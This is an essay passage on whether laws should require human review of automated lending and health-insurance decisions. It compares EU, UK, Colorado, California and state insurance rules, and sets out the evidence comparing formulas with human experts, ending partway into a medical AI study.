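# Should the law require a human backstop when AI makes high-stakes decisions?

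## The decisions and the rules in dispute

A human backstop rule legally requires a person to be the final or fallback decision-maker when an institution uses an automated system. Lawmakers have written such rules for credit, insurance and other fields where one refusal can leave someone without a home or medical treatment. Critics say the rules keep a fallible human process in place of a better automated one. Defenders reply that someone must be able to answer for a refusal and reverse it.

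Much of this argument depends on who sees which document, and when. Two hypothetical cases, with invented numbers, illustrate this.

### Dana's loan

Dana uses her phone to apply for an $8,000 personal loan. She enters her income, rent and employer. The lender checks her identity and adds her credit bureau file, which records her past payments, current balances and recent applications. A statistical model uses all of this to estimate that she has a 14% chance of defaulting.

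That number is a score, which the lender turns into a decision by applying thresholds. Suppose the lender earns $900 on a loan like this if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if she defaults. With *p* as the chance of default, the lender expects to profit when (1 − *p*) × 900 is greater than *p* × 6,000, or when *p* is below about 13%. The lender's credit committee has therefore set a policy that the software approves applications below 10% and refuses those above 13%, while those in between go to an underwriter (an employee who assesses loans). At 14%, the lender would expect to lose about $66 on Dana's loan, so the software refuses her within seconds.

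This is an adverse decision, meaning one that denies, ends, reduces or worsens the terms of something a person sought. It is also a solely automated decision, meaning one reached with no meaningful human involvement. People took part only months earlier, when they chose the data and set the cutoff at 13%.

Dana gets a notice listing the main reasons, including high card balances. One of those balances belongs to a stranger with a similar name. Without it, the model would have returned 9%, and she would have received the money.

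### Walter's rehabilitation

Walter is 58 and has had a stroke. His hospital doctor asks his private insurer to cover two weeks of inpatient rehabilitation. In this process, called prior authorization, the plan evaluates whether it covers a service before the patient receives it, as the health policy organization KFF explains in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Insurers make similar decisions when they review claims during and after care.

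The hospital sends diagnosis codes and 60 pages of scanned notes. The insurer's software checks whether the service needs authorization, extracts facts from the notes and compares them with the insurer's checklist of clinical criteria. If Walter met every criterion, the software would approve the stay immediately. Instead, it recommends denial because it found no evidence that he can tolerate three hours of therapy a day.

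The file now goes to a nurse, who may approve the stay. If the nurse doesn't, a physician may approve or deny it. The physician sees a one-page summary and can open the scanned notes. On page 41, a therapist recorded that Walter managed three hours on two consecutive days. If the physician finds that page and approves the stay, the decision is an override, meaning a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. If the physician denies it, Walter gets a letter giving the reason and explaining how to appeal, first within the company and then, for private coverage, to a reviewer independent of the plan.

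### Where the person comes in

Walter's insurer is subject to human sign-off, the form of the rule that requires a person to make or approve a decision before it takes effect. A good reviewer stops an error before it hurts anyone, but sign-off fails when the reviewer approves every recommendation. A physician with many files to review and a neat summary to rely on has good reason to agree, even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Sign-off also takes time, and Walter is in a hospital bed while he waits.

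Under review on request, the affected person can ask a human to reconsider a decision already made. This would suit Dana better than sign-off. An underwriter who signed off on her refusal would have seen the same wrong balance as the model and had no reason to doubt it, whereas Dana knows which cards are hers. Review on request also takes little staff time, because staff open only the files that people contest. Its weakness is that Dana has to know she can ask, suspect an error, and think an $8,000 loan worth the trouble. And if the employee who handles her complaint merely runs the old file through the model again, the result will still be 14%.

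Oversight by design requires the institution to build and staff a system so that people can monitor, override or stop it. It does not require anyone to open Dana's file or Walter's. An analyst might notice that refusals jumped after the credit bureau changed its data format and switch the model off, sparing a thousand applicants at once. But the same analyst will almost certainly miss Dana's case, because one stranger's card balance does not noticeably change a monthly average. Stopping a system also costs the institution money, so staff may never use their power to do it.

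Sign-off and review on request are worth little without meaningful review. A review is meaningful if the reviewer is trained, has the evidence and the authority to change the result, and does not simply accept the system's output. Walter's physician has the authority and technically has the evidence, but may not read as far as page 41.

### How much is automated already

Lenders have let machines make consumer credit decisions for decades. According to the trade newsletter Fintech Takes, they have long approved or refused small personal loans, card limits and buy-now-pay-later purchases without meaningful human involvement, because paying staff to review each application would wipe out the profit. Employees handle exceptions and large loans. This is industry commentary, and it doesn't give the share of decisions that are automated.

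Upstart (2026), which supplies AI lending models to banks and credit unions, says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". The figure excludes refused applications, which are the decisions that backstop rules mostly concern. Staff at the partner bank may also do some of the work, since the quoted wording covers only Upstart.

British regulators have surveyed AI use across the financial sector. In their 2024 survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and firms classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous (Financial Reporter, *75% of financial services firms using AI*). By the next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 86% of firms had adopted AI, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). These figures cover credit,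 trading, fraud checks and office work together, so they are weak evidence about loans in particular.

Health insurance looks different, at least by the insurers' own account. Sixteen US states surveyed 93 large health insurers, with answers due in January 2025. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, published the answers in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Of the 93 companies, 78 (84%) said they were using AI somewhere in the business. The 76 companies that sell individual plans gave the following answers about prior authorization.

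| Use of AI in prior authorization | Using, planning or exploring | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a service needs authorization | 26 | 7 |
| Reviewing requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Reviewing requests for denial | 9 | 4 |
| Other functions | 20 | 9 |

Insurers were much more willing to automate approvals than denials. One company explained that its model either approves a request or passes it to a human reviewer. The report's summary gives 12% as the share of companies using AI to deny authorizations, but that includes companies still planning or exploring it. Four of the 76 companies, about 5%, were already using it.

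The regulators also asked what share of each company's algorithms run with no human intervention. Of 84 companies, 81 answered 5% or less, including 54 that answered none. These figures don't measure the share of decisions made without a human, because a single algorithm can settle a million requests. The survey also left out scorecards that map a patient's characteristics to a decision by fixed rules, so an insurer could use one to refuse claims automatically and have nothing to report. KFF describes AI systems that help insurers sort cases and make coverage decisions "often without any human involvement".

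Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the same NAIC report, only 18 companies list prior-authorization AI as in production, compared with 29 in the table. The figures are also nearly two years old. The field was already "moving pretty quickly" when Michael Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner who led the work, discussed the results in InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) reports that insurers have since extended AI to flagging patients and recommending care. Medicare, the federal program mainly for older Americans, has since begun testing AI in prior authorization in six states.

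Health insurers denied at least one in eight standard prior authorization requests in 2025 across the three markets in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), so a rule requiring human sign-off on denials would apply to at least that share of requests. Many insurers already pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials made on clinical grounds, but Sausser and Rayasam's *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026) found that some declined to sign the pledge's update a year later.

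### Scores, language models and agents

"AI" in these surveys covers very different tools. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, notes that the health survey deliberately counted generalized linear models, a statistical method much older than the current boom. Dana's score could come from one. The model multiplies each fact about her by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

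*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each *x* is a fact about Dana, such as her card balances, and each *b* is a weight that the lender's analysts estimated from past loans. The same file always gives the same number. Analysts can test the formula on old loans whose outcomes they know and work out which facts put Dana's number over the cutoff.

A language model takes in free text and produces text. In Walter's case it writes the summary. Several insurers told the NAIC that they use or are exploring language models to pull information out of scanned records for a clinician or to condense clinical notes. An underwriter who doubts a score can look at the file behind it, but a physician who works from a summary depends on the model for the evidence as well as the recommendation, and can't tell from the summary that page 41 is missing. Doctors now also use these tools to draft notes and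 authorization requests, and patients use them to draft appeals.

Agents go further and carry out steps by themselves, such as requesting a missing record or filling in a form. Fintech Takes expects them to phone employers to verify a borrower's job and to leave people the unusual cases, perhaps 5% of decisions. The 5% is a guess, and the piece draws on a vendor of such agents. So far firms seem to be giving agents little autonomy. In the latest British survey, 80% of firms had deployed them and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. About 100 firms completed the survey, reporting on their own practices.

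### What "better" could mean

People on both sides claim that their process is better, and they often mean different things by it.

Accuracy is the share of cases a process gets right, and accuracy figures need a comparison. If 900 of 1,000 borrowers repay, a lender who approves everybody is 90% accurate, so a model that sorts 900 of the 1,000 correctly is no more accurate than that lender.

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on cases that are alike. If two underwriters get identical copies of Dana's file and only one lends, that is noise. Different denial rates do not necessarily show noise. Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, reports rates from 2% at some insurers to 25% at others, but those insurers may have received different requests. A fixed scoring formula has no noise of this kind, though it can make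 the same mistake every time. A language model can give different answers to the same file.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted rates match the actual rates. If a lender made loans to 100 people with Dana's score of 14% and about 14 defaulted, the model would be well calibrated at that score. When the lender instead rejects everyone with that score, it turns away about 86 people who would have repaid, even though the model has not malfunctioned. An underwriter can improve on this only with information about an applicant that the model lacks, such as whose card balance it is.

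Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, correct it if it is wrong, and bear consequences for it. Error rates don't measure this. If Walter's wife phones the insurer, there is accountability if she can reach a medical director who must give reasons, can reopen the file and answers to a regulator for wrongful denials, but not if she reaches only a clerk who can do no more than repeat that the system found the criteria unmet. Outside suppliers make accountability harder to achieve. 凤凰网 reports that in the British survey, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of those third-party systems.

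### The question

The dispute is over whether the law should require a person to make, approve or be available to reconsider high-stakes decisions, like Dana's and Walter's, that an institution would otherwise leave to an automated system. Without such a law, a lender could still hire underwriters if it found them useful.

One possible argument for a law requiring a human backstop is that it would produce better outcomes. To show this, supporters need to compare the same kind of cases with and without human review, counting the errors reviewers catch, the good recommendations they overturn, and the delays. Because people also make mistakes, a list of AI errors is not enough.

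Another argument for requiring human review is accountability, which could justify the rule even if reviewers add nothing to accuracy. But anyone making this argument has to show that the reviewer can actually explain and change the decision, and that holding the company responsible would not work just as well.

The last ground is caution while evidence is missing. Anyone who relies on it has to show that evidence is missing for the decision at hand and that mistakes made in the meantime would be hard to undo. The lack of evidence is harder to show for a scoring formula that has been used on loans for decades than for an agent deployed last spring. Lawmakers who adopt a rule on this ground should also state what evidence would be enough to repeal it.

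## What current laws require of a human

Which rule protects Dana or Walter depends mostly on where they live, and some places don't require a person at all. Data protection and consumer laws usually let people request human review, while laws on health coverage usually require a person to sign off. The main example of oversight by design, the European Union's AI Act, won't bind lenders or insurers until December 2027.

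### Review on request in the European Union

France restricted automated judgments of human behavior in 1978, and the EU adopted a version of the rule for all its members in 1995. Article 15 of Directive 95/46 gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated evaluation of things like their creditworthiness or work performance. A company could still automate a decision about a contract, but if it refused the applicant's request, it had to protect their interests, for example by letting them give their point of view.

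The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 covers any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" someone, and its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may make such a decision only when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. The company normally has a month to respond. Decisions that use health data need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, so in Europe Walter would start with more protection than Dana.

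Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a lender can avoid it by putting a person in the process. To limit this, the 2018 joint guidelines from data protection authorities require the person's involvement to be more than "a token gesture" and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to Uber, which had cut off drivers after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown what those employees knew or were qualified to do, and it treated their part as little more than symbolic.

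The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a customer a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain the decision would fall on the bank, which couldn't explain it, and not on the bureau, which could. In this case the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The ruling doesn't settle how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply, so it is unclear whether it covers a score that a lender uses as one of thirty inputs.

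In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used the personal data to reach the result. A formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. For Dana, "without this balance your score would have been 9%" would be far more useful than the formula, because it tells her what to contest.

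The revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated processing. That includes an explanation, a chance to respond, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. This right fits Dana's case better than Article 22 because it doesn't depend on whether the decision was solely automated.

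In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by turning the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The conditions are close to today's exceptions, but a company could call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Lenders would no longer have to worry that their software is unlawful simply because human underwriters exist. People would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. Article 22 applies as written until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a replacement.

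### The United Kingdom has already loosened its version

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. A company may now make solely automated decisions on most of the ordinary grounds for processing personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data such as health records.

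In exchange, the company must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them put their case, get human intervention, and contest the result. Dana's lender could therefore refuse her by software without showing that automation was necessary, provided a person would look at her case if she asked.

The Act also writes the test for human involvement into law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office had already covered this in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation rather than apply it routinely, take additional factors into account, and have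 the authority and competence to go against it. A physician who approves whatever the summary recommends would fail this standard, though the regulator would need something like override records to find out.

### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

American credit law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not to involve a human in the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns Dana down must send her the main reasons, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute the stranger's balance with the credit bureau. Neither act entitles her to have a person at the lender reconsider the loan.

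Colorado will be the first state in this account to add that. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. The legislature's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that legislators introduced the bill on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34–1 and 57–6. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in lending, housing, employment, education, insurance, health care and essential government services.

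The right begins with an "adverse outcome", the Act's term for an adverse decision. If an automated system "materially" influenced the decision, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and can request "meaningful human review". Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition, the reviewer must have "authority to approve, modify, or override a consequential decision" and must be someone who

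- "considers relevant, available primary evidence";
- "is trained to conduct the review";
- "does not default to the system output"; and
- can get enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The requirement to consider primary evidence is the most demanding part for a case like Walter's, because reading the summary alone wouldn't meet it. But Colorado's Act won't help Walter. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, and it exempts health plans and other organizations that federal health-privacy law covers. It also leaves out tools used only to summarize or organize information for human review, so it might not have covered the tool that dropped page 41 even without the insurers' exemption.

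### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

Dana's lender must offer review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act doesn't define. If the test is whether reviews make the lender money, it could eliminate the right to review. Suppose each review costs $60 in staff time, and one in 20 finds a borrower whose true risk is 9% instead of 14%. On the earlier figures, a loan at 9% risk has an expected profit of $279. The lender would spend $1,200 on 20 reviews to gain $279, so it would not consider them commercially reasonable.

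The Colorado Attorney General (2026), who must write the detailed rules, proposed a wider test in a draft of 11 August. The test weighs the cost of review and the company's size against the harm to the person, how reversible that harm is, and what the evidence could add. The company has to prove its case with specific evidence. The draft presumes that review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies a basic human need, and gives the example of a landlord who won't renew a tenant's lease. Denying Dana an $8,000 personal loan probably doesn't qualify, since Dana can apply elsewhere next week.

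The draft also shows how little a "review" may involve. In one example, a store refuses to give a shopper its credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at any underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with a statute that defines review by whether the reviewer considers primary evidence. A borrower with an accurate file and a 14% score might likewise get only a check of the software.

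The draft is much stronger on Dana's real problem, the wrong balance. Once a company corrects someone's data, it must redo the decision with the correct data if the person asks. If the company got the data from a third party and has no documents showing they are accurate, the person's word is enough to establish the error. The lender would rerun Dana's file, get 9% and approve the loan. The right to correction is arguably what helps Dana most in Colorado, because it doesn't require an underwriter to exercise any judgment.

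For cases that do need judgment, the Colorado Attorney General's August draft required, wherever feasible, a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. Management could not steer or punish the reviewer, and the reviewer could not use an automated decision system for help. The company had 45 days to answer with reasons specific to the evidence, and had to suspend its refusal in the meantime where possible.

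### Colorado's unfinished rules and the xAI lawsuit

The attorney general issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Final rules are due by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the standards for reviewers still go further than the statute. Banking and technology groups pressed for more time and warned of conflicts with existing law, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations argued that companies could use the draft to evade responsibility.

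One dispute is about when the law applies if a person was involved from the start. Under the October draft, regulators would presume that a system influenced a decision if its output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision matched it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same answer independently. That is logically correct, but the result is the same whether the reviewer read the file or agreed without opening it, and only the company has records that could show which happened. Making the company produce them seems fair. The draft lets it rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review.

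A company can also rebut the presumption by showing that it consistently applied a hard cutoff. This could be a large loophole if a cutoff on a model's score counts. Dana's lender could then argue that it refused her under its 13% policy and that the model only supplied the number. SCHUFA, the scoring company, similarly argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision.

For now, nobody can enforce any of this. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 law. The federal government joined the case two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department claimed that the law violated the Constitution's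 equal protection clause by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups. It did not challenge human review, and the replacement Act contains no duty to prevent such disparities.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), to which the state agreed, then stayed enforcement of both the old law and any replacement passed in the same session. The attorney general can't begin enforcement over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to file that request, so the ruling may well come after the Act takes effect.

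Only the attorney general can enforce the review right, because the Act gives individuals no new right to sue. A lender that ignored every request in January would therefore face no action under the Act for those refusals, even if the state later won. Once enforcement begins, companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before facing action. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw complains that this phrase is undefined and not binding.

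### California's opt-out or appeal

California's privacy regulator has finished its rules, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's Act. Under them, a company that uses automated technology for a significant decision must either let people opt out and use another process, or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California makes exceptions, including for some hiring and admissions tools.

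California's rules apply only when the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the company uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A company that involves such a person doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. So California, like the EU and Britain, lets companies either involve a competent human before the decision or provide one on request afterwards. In Colorado, involving a human before the decision doesn't automatically remove the right to one afterwards.

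The rules also miss many high-stakes decisions. They cover only larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, and Zweifel-Keegan lists insurance among the fields that Colorado covers and California doesn't. Lending is on California's list, but the underlying privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That includes most of what a lender collects from a loan applicant, so Dana would probably get nothing under the rules.

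### Clinicians and health-insurance denials

Lawmakers have chosen sign-off most often in health insurance, because a patient can't wait 45 days for a reviewer when the question is whether to begin rehabilitation this week.

California's Senate Bill 1120, signed in 2024, was the first of the recent laws. Arizona's House Bill 2175, Maryland's House Bill 820, Nebraska's Legislative Bill 77 and Texas's Senate Bill 815 followed in 2025. Their requirements differ. The last column of the table covers only the provision listed beside it, because general state law on insurers' medical reviews often already allows only physicians to deny care on clinical grounds.

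| State | In force | Operative provision | Does this provision require a clinician to make or approve a denial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Yes, a physician or other qualified professional must decide |
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" | Not expressly |
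| Maryland | October 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care, or replace the clinician's role | Not expressly, though it protects the clinician's role |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care | Not expressly |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source | Yes, the medical director must review each denial individually |

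In Nebraska, an insurer could comply with this provision by adding almost any other basis for the denial, perhaps just a physician's brief agreement. The Texas wording is much stricter on its face. If Walter's software recommends denial and the physician agrees, the software has arguably made the denial "partly". Arizona comes closest to describing good review because it requires the director to exercise independent medical judgment. But none of these provisions sets a minimum time per file or requires the physician to open the original notes.

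The federal government has a similar rule for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise must review the request. The plan must also base its decision on the patient's own circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. The Medicare agency's February 2024 guidance allowed plans to use algorithms to assist with these decisions, but not to deny care based on patterns in a larger data set while ignoring the individual patient. Several lawsuits accuse insurers of doing this. The agency has said that licensed clinicians will also make any decision against coverage in the six-state test of AI for traditional Medicare.

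Most Americans with insurance through a job fall outside the state laws. Many employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) stops states from regulating these self-insured plans as insurance, and KFF's employer surveys show that about two in three covered workers are in them. If Walter's employer has such a plan, his state's AI law can't require a physician to sign his denial, even if the insurer uses the same software for plans the law does cover.

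Walter would still have a federal right to review, but only if he or his wife appeals. The person who decides the appeal can't be the one who denied the claim or that person's subordinate, and can't defer to the first decision. On a medical question, the plan must also consult a health professional who had no part in the original denial. These rules predate the current AI tools by two decades, and they compare well with the new rules as a description of meaningful review.

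### Oversight by design in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and regulates how companies build and run those systems. Its rules apply even if no one complains, and they don't require a signature. In private finance, high-risk uses include evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. They don't include a private insurer's decisions on claims or prior authorization. The Act would cover the system that set the price of Walter's policy, but not the one that recommended denying his rehabilitation.

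Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. A bank could satisfy both articles with a small monitoring team.

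Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements if the system's output affects them badly enough. The article doesn't give them a right to a new decision, so someone who wants a refusal reconsidered has to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive.

The 2026 amendments known as the AI omnibus moved these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so no lender has to follow them for another year. Some lenders may argue that the duties will never apply to them, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as AI leave out some uses of logistic regression, the kind of formula that could have produced Dana's score. Whether that exempts ordinary credit scorecards is unsettled. An exemption would be odd, since the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, and it would reward lenders for choosing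 older methods. The GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, so it doesn't have this problem.

### The federal push against state laws

U.S. state rules may not last. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a March 2026 White House framework called on Congress to override many of them. Barnes & Thornburg connects both to the department's intervention in Colorado. Neither document repeals state law by itself, which would take Congress or a court. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado and California rules to start on schedule.

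The health-insurance laws may be harder for Congress to preempt than the general ones. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute normally doesn't displace state insurance regulation unless it deals specifically with insurance. Congress could write a preemption law that does, but a bill drafted with only chatbots and AI developers in mind might remove Dana's right to review and leave the rules on Walter's denial in place.

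### A human for refusals, and rarely any proof

Many of these laws require human involvement only when a decision goes against the person it affects. The 1995 directive let companies automate a contract decision if they granted the request. Germany's data protection act similarly lets an insurer use software to settle a claim if it pays in full. Colorado's right to review applies only to adverse outcomes, and the American health laws cover denials, delays and reductions in care. The text of Article 22 of the GDPR is broader, but people rarely contest decisions in their favor.

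This makes sense if the aim is to protect the applicant. It also fits what insurers told state regulators, since far more of them reported automating approvals than denials. But it means that reviewers may rescue a good borrower whom the model refused but will never see the bad loans it approved, even though borrowers who can't repay suffer too. To avoid the cost of reviewing refusals, a lender could also approve more marginal applicants or discourage them from applying.

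Hardly any of the laws require evidence that human review improves decisions. They require reviewers to have training, authority and access to the file, which a company can document without knowing whether its reviewers make good decisions. The Colorado Attorney General's August draft would have made companies record who reviewed each case, when, on what evidence and with what result. A regulator could use these records to calculate how often reviewers override the system, but not how often they were right to. The draft treats a full reversal as an indication that the review was meaningful, although a careless reviewer can reverse a correct decision.

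A Medicare agency rule may come closest to an outcome test. It makes many health plans publish how many prior authorization requests they deny and how many of those denials they reverse on appeal. A high reversal rate suggests that the first decisions were poor, but it doesn't show whether the software or the physician made the first mistake, and it leaves out patients who never appealed.

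## The case against: the rules protect human error

Critics of these laws say that researchers have been comparing human judgment with formulas and models for seventy years, and that most of the evidence favors the machine. Their argument has five steps:

1. People decide similar cases differently, and prejudice explains some of the differences.
2. Analysts can run a model on thousands of past cases, count its errors and revise it, which is much harder to do with an underwriter.
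3. On some tasks, models already make fewer errors than the people who would otherwise decide.
4. A law that requires a person without comparing the two keeps the worse process wherever the model is better.
5. Legislators write these laws for the decisions that matter most, so each extra error does more harm.

The last two steps amount to a multiplication:

cost of the rule = *N* × (*e*₁ − *e*₀) × *L*

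The harm added by the rule is *N*(*e*₁ − *e*₀)*L*, where *N* is the number of decisions, *e*₁ the error rate under the rule, *e*₀ the error rate of the model alone, and *L* the average harm from an error. With a million decisions, error rates of 10% and 8%, and $5,000 of harm per error, the rule adds $100 million of harm. If reviewers catch more mistakes than they add, *e*₁ is lower than *e*₀ and the rule reduces harm.

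Under most human backstop rules, *e*₁ is the error rate of a model and a person together. Most of the critics' evidence compares a person alone with a model alone, so it supports step 3 much better than step 4.

### Seventy years of formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways to turn facts about a person into a forecast, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. An expert can weigh the facts in their head, which Meehl called clinical prediction, or a formula can combine them. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula was at least as accurate as the expert.

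In *Robophobia*, the law professor Andrew Woods cites three later meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) that support Meehl. One of them, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies from medicine, psychology and related fields. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 65 were close to ties. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found a wider gap in hiring. Predictions correlated 0.44 with later job performance when a formula combined the information about applicants, and 0.28 when experts combined it.

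So the literature supports the claim that formulas rarely do worse than people more firmly than the claim that they usually do better. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable because it costs less, but a law requiring a person would waste money without adding errors.

Grove and colleagues also found that the formulas outperformed the experts by more when the experts had interviewed the person. This suggests that a conversation with Dana might not reveal what her file leaves out. But Dana would be pointing out one false entry rather than sitting for a general interview.

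In Meehl's example of a case like Dana's, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should overrule the formula, because the injury is decisive and the formula doesn't account for it. The stranger's balance in Dana's file is the same kind of fact. But experts think they see such facts too often, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 about clinicians left free to make exceptions.

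### Two underwriters, two prices

*Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an experiment at an insurance company, which they call a noise audit. Executives wrote realistic case descriptions, and underwriters priced the same cases independently. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two. Executives expected a gap of about 10%. The median was 55%, as when one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $16,700 for the same customer. Among claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, the median was 43%.

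Noise matters because it adds to error just as a consistent lean does. If bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of judgments about the same case, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right premium is $12,000. Underwriters' quotes average that amount with a standard deviation of $3,000, so their mean squared error is 9 million. A formula that always quotes $14,000 has no noise and a bias of $2,000, so its mean squared error is 4 million. By this measure the formula is much better, even though it overcharges every customer and the underwriters overcharge about half.

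The audit measured disagreement among underwriters, and nobody knew the right premiums. It shows that many of the underwriters were badly wrong, but not that a model would have been right. Averaging the independent judgments of four underwriters also halves the noise without a model, and the book recommends such averaging. The audit is still evidence against the usual human backstop, in which one reviewer decides alone.

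### Simulated patients

Recent evidence from medicine involves much harder judgments than Meehl's formulas could handle. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system coordinates several AI agents that, like a panel of doctors, question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses.

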